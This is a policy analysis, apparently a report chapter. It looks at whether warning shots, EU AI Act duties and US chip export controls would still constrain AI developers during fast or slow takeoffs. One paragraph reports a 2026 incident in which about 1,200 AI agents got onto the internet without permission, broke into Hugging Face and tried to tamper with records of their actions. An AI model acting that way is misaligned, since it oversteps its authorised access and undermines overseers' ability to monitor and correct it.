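Governments sometimes move far faster than usual when they are frightened. If a takeoff frightened them enough, they would set up levers faster just when it mattered. People who study AI risk disagree about whether a slow or a fast takeoff would be more likely to frighten governments that much.

The usual view favours a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post reconstructing OpenAI's strategy, observes that regulation often responds to events, and that governments then need time to draft, approve and implement it. Time is most useful to them when very powerful systems are already in use but human-level general AI does not yet exist. A slow takeoff gives them more of this time and leaves more room for warning shots, which are accidents that alarm people without being disastrous.

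A reply to the post suggested that unusually rapid change might help by provoking an unusually strong backlash. Most people are wary of new technology, and gradual change gives them time to get used to each step.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning to lead to effective action, which make it possible to compare these arguments. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It must be sudden, surprise people, and make a strong impression on them. They must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. Compared with a fast takeoff, a slow one makes the conditions about timing and a ready policy easier to meet, but those about suddenness and surprise harder.

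The post's examples suggest that the harm an event causes is a poor predictor of whether governments will act. Covid caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, few people outside the security world took much notice. A 2021 attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did no physical damage but led to petrol queues and White House involvement. The post supports an immediate halt to advanced AI and uses these cases to argue against waiting for a warning, but they would also be a problem for anyone counting on a warning to prompt action.

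Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on separate hacking tests. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident was sudden, surprising, and plainly the work of AI. Yet in late September, Parekh (2026) found in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that governments were still mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

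Even a frightening event might not slow developers down by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leading company and its follower equally. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent whoever wins. If a warning convinces both companies that a disaster would cause a loss of 500 instead of 50, each company's expected loss rises from 10 to 100 whether it wins or loses, so neither has a new reason to drop out.

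If each company thinks itself the more careful, the warning can make the race worse. Suppose a company puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent if it wins and 20 percent if its rival does. Winning then reduces its expected loss by 5 if a disaster would mean a loss of 50, and by 50 if the loss would be 500. In this model, a warning slows the race only if it leads someone to use a lever that changes the rewards, such as making developers pay for harm.

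*Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, questions whether governments need a disaster before they take AI seriously. It argues that once politicians understand that AI could kill them along with everyone else, they should take it as seriously as a possible war. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because governments used that early understanding to build the weapons. After World War II, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on the details.

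American policy in 2026 supports the idea that visible AI capability can prompt a government to act even without a catastrophe. Amodei credits Mythos Preview with making policymakers more willing to act, and the White House, which had favoured light regulation, issued its order in June. By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, under a framework the administration had not made public.

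Moving so quickly had drawbacks. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at this libertarian think tank, complained that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". A government in a hurry can easily end up with a lever that developers fear but can't predict, and unpublished rules give them little idea how to comply. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

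Governments would probably act faster in a fast public takeoff than in a slow one, though a takeoff ten times faster wouldn't necessarily make them act ten times faster. In an internal takeoff, outsiders would see few of the small accidents that a slow takeoff would produce, and little of the startling progress that might frighten governments into acting.

### Opportunities that close early

Some levers have to be used before a takeoff ends, and some before it begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse identify several kinds of work that would be difficult or impossible to leave until later, though they think some work can wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for example, there is limited value in paying people to search harder by hand today.

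One lever is setting precedents. Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies are when a takeoff starts. Early rules can last a long time. For example, the main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Another lever is choosing who will be in charge. Politicians and company heads typically serve for years, so whoever is in charge when a fast takeoff begins will probably still be in charge when it ends.

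Bargains between rivals have the tightest deadline. Before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China could each gain from a promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make the promise, and it may lose interest well before then, as soon as it is confident of winning. Even a slow takeoff could therefore leave little time for a bargain if one country pulled clearly ahead in the first year.

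## Do market access rules still bind when the best systems are not on sale?

Market access rules work only on companies that want to sell. Few companies that dislike a market's conditions can afford to sell only elsewhere or not at all. A toy maker has no use for unsold toys, but an AI developer may well benefit from keeping a system unsold, because it can use that system to build the next one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

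The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply only if the developer makes the model available on the EU market, whether free or for a fee. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services and apps that contain the model as ways of making it available. The developer must document how it built and tested the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

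Developers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats these models as a "systemic risk". Developers must test the models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than a set amount of computing. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

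These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents and get access to models to test them, even before release. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine, which *Article 101* in the same edition caps at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

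The maximum fine, three percent of a year's turnover, is about eleven days' sales. For a fast-growing company it is fewer days of current sales, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover. If sales have grown fivefold since then, the maximum is about two days' worth. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel it. In a fast takeoff, a developer might worry more about losing its European customers than about the fine.

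The EU took five years and three months to get from the Commission's proposal to these powers, longer than any fast or moderate takeoff. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations.

The EU has already spent that time, so its influence now depends on how quickly officials use their powers. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to fine (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

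### The Brussels effect at different speeds

European rules matter most for a takeoff if they also change what developers do outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" and gave five conditions for it. The EU needs a market too large for companies to give up, the political will to set strict rules, and officials able to enforce them. The rules must target something that can't easily move out of their reach, such as consumers. And making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or expensive. Data protection met all five conditions well enough that Microsoft extended the main European privacy rights to its customers worldwide.

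In a slow takeoff led by private companies, AI could also meet the conditions under which Europe's market access rules bind. Developers would sell one improved model after another, Europe would account for a large share of their sales for many years, and officials could learn from each release. The case that the rules would lose force in a fast takeoff rests on three arguments of unequal strength: developers would give up the European market to win the race, officials could not keep up, and companies would move away from Europe.

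A large market gives regulators strong leverage over developers, but less of it when takeoff is fast. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of a developer's sales. If sales are steady, leaving Europe for a ten-year takeoff costs the developer two years' revenue, while leaving for a six-month takeoff costs it only a tenth of one year's. In the shorter case, the developer may decide to leave if complying would delay it by a month and its closest rival is three weeks behind.

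Enforcement is also a weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. National authorities, which enforce many of the other rules, were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their single point of contact, according to Yicai. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A faster takeoff would give the same officials more models to check in less time.

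National governments could well block a new law that hurt their own interests, as pessimists argue, but the Commission can already fine a model developer or request that it withdraw a model without one.

The claim that developers would move away is much weaker, because the Act applies to models sold in Europe, wherever they are developed. A company that moves its laboratory from Paris to Texas still has the same duties for a model it sells in Paris. Moving helps only with systems that the company doesn't offer in Europe.

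Takeoff speed may affect the political will to enforce these rules, and the EU has already loosened its timetable while AI was advancing quickly. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring by sixteen months, to December 2027. It postponed those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delays. The law also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, so the companies that could cause a takeoff gained no extra time.

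Whether a company can cheaply make a separate version for Europe depends on the rule. A developer can add a label or a warning for European users alone. It can't easily test a model for dangerous abilities, or protect it from theft, only in Europe, because the file that thieves want is the same everywhere. Some of the Act's most useful duties for a takeoff are therefore the hardest to confine to Europe. But a developer can release a model in America immediately and in Europe months later, and during a fast takeoff those months may be decisive.

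### How far the Act has spread

The evidence from companies outside Europe is mixed. The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, and OpenAI has extended its watermarks to audio. Signing doesn't prove that the EU AI Act changed anyone's conduct, because several of these companies were already publishing safety policies and testing their models.

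Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models. In 2024 it had also kept some of its image-handling models out of the EU while releasing them elsewhere, blaming unpredictable European regulation. That dispute was mainly about data protection, but it showed that a large developer could choose to leave the EU out of a release.

Foreign governments have copied parts of the Act, often in a weaker form. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, sets stricter duties for "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Its maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) compares the Act with a Texas bill that made a similar distinction between selling an AI system and using it oneself. Legislators removed most of the bill's duties on private companies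 before passing a later version. Governments have adopted the Act's ideas more readily than its penalties, which matter most when a developer is in a hurry.

### Does a fast takeoff mean a race between governments?

Much of the pessimism about Europe's influence assumes that governments would run AI development during a fast takeoff, much as the United States ran the Manhattan Project. In that case European customers would hardly matter, since a state can pay for its own computers. The EU AI Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

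Either a state or a private company could lead a takeoff, whether it is fast or slow. The clearest evidence of acceleration so far is METR's study of Anthropic, a private company that sells to the public. In a slow takeoff, a government could run an AI programme for ten years without selling anything, and so escape market access rules throughout.

The EU would keep some influence if a fast takeoff happened through products on sale and officials used their existing powers within weeks. Developers might welcome rules that also held back their rivals, particularly if executives and shareholders were worried about losing control of their systems. The EU would have much less influence if a private company went through most of the takeoff internally, because the Commission might never have a sale to block.

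### Systems that never go on sale

Developers already use their best systems before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. An updated version of *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's early 2026 estimate that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. If progress became ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal twenty months of progress at the old pace.

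It is unclear whether the Act covers these systems. Pistillo examined each relevant clause and still calls the question open. Much of the difficulty comes from the Act's distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software and tools that let it act. The Act covers a system once a developer puts it "into service", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". *AI Behind Closed Doors* reasonably concludes that this includes internal use. For a model, however, the Act mentions only placing it on the market.

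Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, partly closes this gap. If a developer builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. An AI researcher needs tools to write code and run experiments, so Pistillo thinks most models used internally would come under the Act this way.

The same recital also exempts a model from the duties if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could cite the exemption, and the Commission could respond that it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

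The Act also exempts AI built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow and would not cover AI that helps build the developer's next product. The chapter draws on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research to develop products. Under that test, a small model built to study deception would probably count as scientific, but a system that makes training runs more efficient would not. The comparison is limited because some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. A developer could also run a project that produced both a scientific paper and a better training method.

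The Commission could have settled more of this in its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. It had promised to clarify what developers must do before they sell a model, but the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final text. The guidelines are also not binding. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and a case could easily take years. Until then a developer can act on the reading it prefers, so an unclear duty would do little to constrain developers in a fast takeoff.

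Even if a ruling went in the Commission's favour, developers could still avoid the Act. It covers a developer's own use of a system only if the system or its output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of an overseas company that runs an automated researcher abroad and shares the results with staff in a European office. That company could stop sharing the results, which would be inconvenient but much less damaging than giving up its European customers.

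### What regulators can see

Even if the Act covers internal systems, officials still learn much less about them than about products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, points out that developers must give the Commission a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a system that stays inside the company, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. The company must report serious incidents at any stage, but those reports would not show how fast its systems were improving.

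The code of practice requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, and the developer decides what counts as material. Suppose a company retrains its internal system a little every night and gives it a new tool each week. Each change might seem immaterial, but after three months the system could be very different from the one the company assessed.

California and New York have gone further than the EU in one respect. Their laws require large developers to send regulators quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, whether or not they sell those models. But developers don't have to hand over the underlying test results, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries independently. Both laws also require an assessment before "extensive" internal use but don't define "extensive".

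A bill in the US Senate shows how hard it is to fix this by adding powers. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, data and models, but officials would first need to know which developer to ask. It would also ban developers from deploying a system without complying, but only once the system was released outside the company. A developer that kept its system in-house could therefore ignore the rules on handing over information for years, and officials might find out only from a whistleblower.

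### Why developers still need customers

The best reason to expect market access rules to keep some force is that AI development is extremely expensive. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, mostly for computing. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. Developers' revenue and spending plans have both grown very quickly since then.

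A developer can't cover a gap of that size from savings, so it has to sell more or persuade investors that it will. A government that could close a large market would therefore threaten the developer's funding as well as its current income, and investors might object well before any ban took effect. If takeoff lasted several years, the developer would have to buy new hardware several times, so the threat would remain serious.

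The threat of losing a market would be weaker in a fast takeoff, because the developer would already have most of the hardware it was going to use. Closing a market could even speed the developer up at first. Suppose it uses half its computing for research and half to serve customers, a fifth of whom are European. If the EU banned its products, it could move a tenth of its computing to research, which would give its researchers a fifth more than before. The developer might have a net gain in computing over six months, but over three years it would probably lose more than it gained, because lower sales would leave it less money for new chips.

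A developer can also keep selling last year's compliant model while reserving its newest one for research. Its revenue then depends on European approval, but its best system doesn't. Kwon and Casper mention connecting the two by barring a company from selling any product until it shows that its internal systems follow the rules. The Commission could then act before the best system reached the market, by withholding approval from the products that fund it.

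Such a rule would give the EU real influence over an internal takeoff at a company that still needed customers, but it would fail against a developer with enough money to finish without selling anything more. It would also need clear legal authority, which might take years to obtain, and a way to find out about systems the company had not disclosed, which is why Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

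### New York's taxi medallions

New York's taxi licences show how a rule can lose most of its force while people still obey it. A licence, called a medallion, gave its owner the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed a cab in the street (Song, 2018, *New York City Medallion Market's Rise, Fall, and Regulation Implications*). The city limited the number of medallions, and there were 13,587 in 2019. Uber arrived in 2011 and let passengers book a car by phone, so its drivers didn't need a medallion.

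New York's taxi medallions, the licences for yellow cabs, at first seemed unaffected by Uber. Their price was still about $1.05 million in 2014, three years after Uber arrived, according to Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have*. Estimates of the peak vary, and Taxi Times puts it at $1.3 million in 2013. In March 2017 a medallion sold for $241,000. By then the city had about 60,000 app and black cars, more than four for every yellow cab. New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* (2020) gives an average price of $164,518 for November 2019.

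The city's taxi commission was slow to accept that medallion prices were falling. When newspapers reported in November 2014 that prices had fallen 17 percent, a commission spokesperson called the findings "speculative" and "misleading", according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014). Lenders had also misjudged the market. The commissioner, Meera Joshi, later told Marketplace (2017) that banks had trusted medallions because they believed it would never change.

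Apps were only one cause of the crash. The task force also blamed speculation, risky lending and poor oversight, which had left owners with debts they could not repay once their income fell. Average daily fares per taxi fell by 52 percent between September 2013 and September 2019, much less than medallion prices did. The fall in prices therefore overstates how much business the apps took, though losing half the fares was still serious.

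New York regained some control by regulating the app cars, which by then carried most of the passengers. In August 2018 the city council froze most new licences for them, initially for a year, and the city later extended the limits. A minimum pay rule for app drivers followed in early 2019. These measures did not restore medallions to their old value.

The city took seven years to do this, even though officials could count Uber's cars and refuse to license more. Every car needed a licence from the taxi commission and picked up its passengers in public. The EU would lack that advantage in an internal takeoff, because an AI system working inside an American company needs no European licence and has no European customers. The system does need many chips, which are much harder to hide.

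## Do chip export controls still matter once a takeoff has begun?

Export controls keep new chips from reaching a rival country, but they do nothing about the chips it already has. If a takeoff starts tomorrow and lasts six months, a control that begins tomorrow will change little, while one that began four years ago may largely decide how much computing power each side has. In a ten-year takeoff, a new control has time to matter, but smugglers and foreign chip makers also have time to defeat it.

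### Why governments can control chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest (Stanford HAI, 2026). One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips and relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Washington therefore needs the cooperation of only a few companies and friendly governments to restrict the world's supply.

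Inspectors can also count chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. A count would not reveal the theft of a file, because the owner still has the original.

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China, and it tightened the rules a year later. It also restricts sales of chip-making machines, and since December 2024 it has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory.

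### The stock and the flow

Export controls limit only the new chips a country can add, not those it has already installed, so their effect depends on how much of its computing power will arrive during the takeoff.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will too, and after t years will be 2.5^t times its present size.

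In this example, the American stock is 72 and the Chinese stock is 10. Both would grow at the world rate, but from the first day of the takeoff a new control halves what China can add.

| Length of takeoff | US stock at the end | Chinese stock without the new control | Chinese stock with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 114 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 18% |
| 1 year | 180 | 25 | 17.5 | 30% |
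| 3 years | 1,125 | 156 | 83 | 47% |

The same control is more than twice as effective in the three-year takeoff as in the six-month one. If officials need three months to issue it, the reduction in the six-month case falls to 10 percent. Controls issued before the takeoff don't have this problem. Nobody knows how much computing power China would have had without them, but if it would have had twice as much, they will have halved its stock before the takeoff begins.

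These numbers vary somewhat between developers because their computing power grows at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. For a developer growing that fast, new chips matter even in a fast takeoff.

Real controls also take longer to work than the table assumes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that data centres often leave new chips in their boxes for weeks or months, so a blocked delivery may not affect research until well into a short takeoff. Buyers can also stock up before a rule takes effect. Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before controls on it began in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese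 alternative to Nvidia's, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out only in 2026. A one-year takeoff that started with the memory controls would have ended before they caused a serious shortage.

A gap in computing power could matter more during a takeoff than it does now. If OpenAI's hardware could do the work of twenty million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, a rival with the same software and a seventh of the hardware would have the equivalent of fewer than three million. Even if the pace of research rose only with the square root of computing power, the larger developer would move about 2.6 times as fast, making as much progress in six months as its rival would in about sixteen.

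National totals are only a rough guide to this, because no country pools all its chips. China could concentrate its smaller stock on one project while American companies competed with one another, but it would have to connect many data centres to do so. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A rival could also partly make up for scarce hardware by stealing better software.

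American export controls don't restrain American developers. If one of them leads the takeoff, the controls can make the takeoff safer only by widening that lead, which would let the company or its government slow down without being overtaken. Amodei relies on this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for limits on the pace of AI development at home and coordination with China on safety, while "holding the line on export controls". But unless a rule or an agreement makes the leading company slow down, it could use the extra months to go faster.

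### How the controls wear out

In a slow takeoff, China could get more computing by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making its own.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, roughly a third of all the country's AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese grey-market dealers by their likely sales. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

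Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, to about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, smugglers could bring in 240,000 during a six-month takeoff, about an eighth of what China had at the end of 2025. Over five years, they could bring in more than China's entire end-of-2025 stock.

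Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. Renting suits a fast takeoff better than smuggling, because a developer can start work as soon as it has a contract and a connection. But renting is also easier to stop. The owner keeps the chips and can end the customer's access in a day, and it probably wants to buy more chips, which would give it a reason to comply with American rules.

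Building a domestic chip industry takes longest. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is Huawei's main constraint. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

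Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power capacity, will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. If such forecasts are right, export controls on chip-making machines and memory would keep much of their force through a moderate takeoff and into the early part of a slow one. The forecasts are less reliable for the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced chip-making machines and Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to make up for its less precise manufacturing.

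### American policy in December 2026

The US government has repeatedly changed how much it lets Nvidia sell to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then imposed its own limits on H20 imports. Tom's Hardware reports that President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, but that Chinese companies couldn't order it until several months later, and then only for certain institutions and uses.

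The latest change tightened the export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that supply "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The department filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

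Three days is quick enough for any takeoff, but the rule gives existing data centres 90 days, half of a six-month takeoff, to get a licence for Chinese customers they already serve. A data centre that ignores the deadline risks losing access to future chips. That threat would be serious over five years but weak if the takeoff ended before the next delivery. To cut off rented computing in a fast takeoff, the government would need a much shorter deadline and an immediate penalty.

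The timing also suggests other motives. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came out as Trump left for a meeting with President Xi Jinping, and as the Commerce Department faced claims that it had ignored smuggling. A government that uses controls to bargain may trade them away before a takeoff makes them valuable.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had obeyed the law. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after it blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is investigating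 chip smuggling and has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors are treating the company as a witness.

Senators also want to know how officials handled chip smuggling cases. Insiders told CBS News that cases had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls but have not become law.

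The court cases show how hard inspections can be. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege auditors from the server maker Super Micro saw non-working dummies after the real machines had left for China. Before a government inspection in December 2025, a broker and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, nearly a year after the inspection, and a fast takeoff could start and finish in that time. His sentencing is set for September 2027.

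### Sell or withhold?

Supporters of tighter controls want to close these gaps. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends stronger memory controls and location verification, which would let a seller check where its chips are. The Council on Foreign Relations warns against selling more H200s. By its estimate, three million of them exported in 2026 would add more computing than China's own chip makers could supply before 2028 or 2029.

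Nvidia argues that restrictions deprive American companies of a large market and push China to develop its own chips. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since fallen below 60 percent. His view has some technical support. Epoch notes that controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, where they find faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei's software is still far less mature than Nvidia's, but more users would help improve it.

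China would probably build its own chip industry even without export controls, which weakens Nvidia's argument. Beijing limited H20 imports when they were available, and has pushed its data centres to use domestic chips. Huawei's main constraints are shortages of memory and advanced chipmaking machines, and withholding Nvidia's chips relieves neither.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, while American AI developers such as Amodei's Anthropic are short of them and would benefit if fewer went to China. The government has partly accepted the developers' concern. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a licensing policy under which H200 exporters must show that sales to China won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers.

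Takeoff speed affects which side has the better case. If a fast takeoff begins next year, a chip sold to China today will be part of its stock, and no later rule can take it back. Withholding that chip would clearly help the United States, because Huawei would have no time to replace it. If the takeoff is ten years away, today's chips will be obsolete by then, and the growth of Huawei's industry will matter more. Nvidia's argument is therefore strongest if the takeoff is late or slow. Even then, it is a much stronger argument for selling finished chips than for selling the machines that make them.

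### Does China's small lag show that controls fail?

Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of about seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from China and are still some months behind the best American models.

That is a small lag for a country with a seventh of the computing, but it is weak evidence that hardware doesn't matter. Following is easier than leading, because developers can read published research, study released products and train their own models on those products' answers. Smuggled and rented chips also helped, so the small lag partly reflects poor enforcement. And nobody can observe how much further ahead Chinese developers would be if they could have bought chips freely.

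Some evidence suggests that the chip shortage hurts Chinese developers. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

The comparison also leaves out unreleased American models, and in an internal takeoff the gap could grow quickly. Suppose a Chinese developer starts seven months behind. Over the next six months, the American leader advances at ten times the old pace and the Chinese developer at twice the old pace. The leader makes 60 months' worth of progress and the follower 12, so the gap grows from 7 months' worth to 55. A follower that could copy each new product would do much better, but in an internal takeoff the leader doesn't release any. The follower would have to steal the model or repeat the research, which would require chips.

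### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has lost control of a software technology before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and generally let companies export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper has to try. Netscape sold its leading web browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

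By then strong encryption had already spread. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters published the program's code as a book because the export rules did not cover printed text. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the controls were losing them sales to foreign competitors without making anyone safer. In January 2000 the government let them export most retail encryption with keys of any length, after a review.

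Export controls on encryption worked for several years. Netscape and other large companies with offices and profits to lose obeyed them, and most foreign users got the weaker product. The rules failed against individuals who could copy a file. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which attackers could exploit.

Model weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training a model, are much more like PGP than like a chip, because they are a file that anyone with a leaked copy can duplicate. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Even an enforced rule could do little about weights that a developer had already published or a thief had already copied, so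 controls on weights have to prevent the first leak to be useful in a takeoff.

Unlike model weights, chips can't be copied. Each one has to be made in a factory, and smugglers who want a hundred thousand have to get all of them past customs. A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. A country that stole the leading model wouldn't have to train it, but it would still need chips for every copy it ran, though better software could reduce the number.

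## Can rules tied to amounts of computing keep up with better algorithms?

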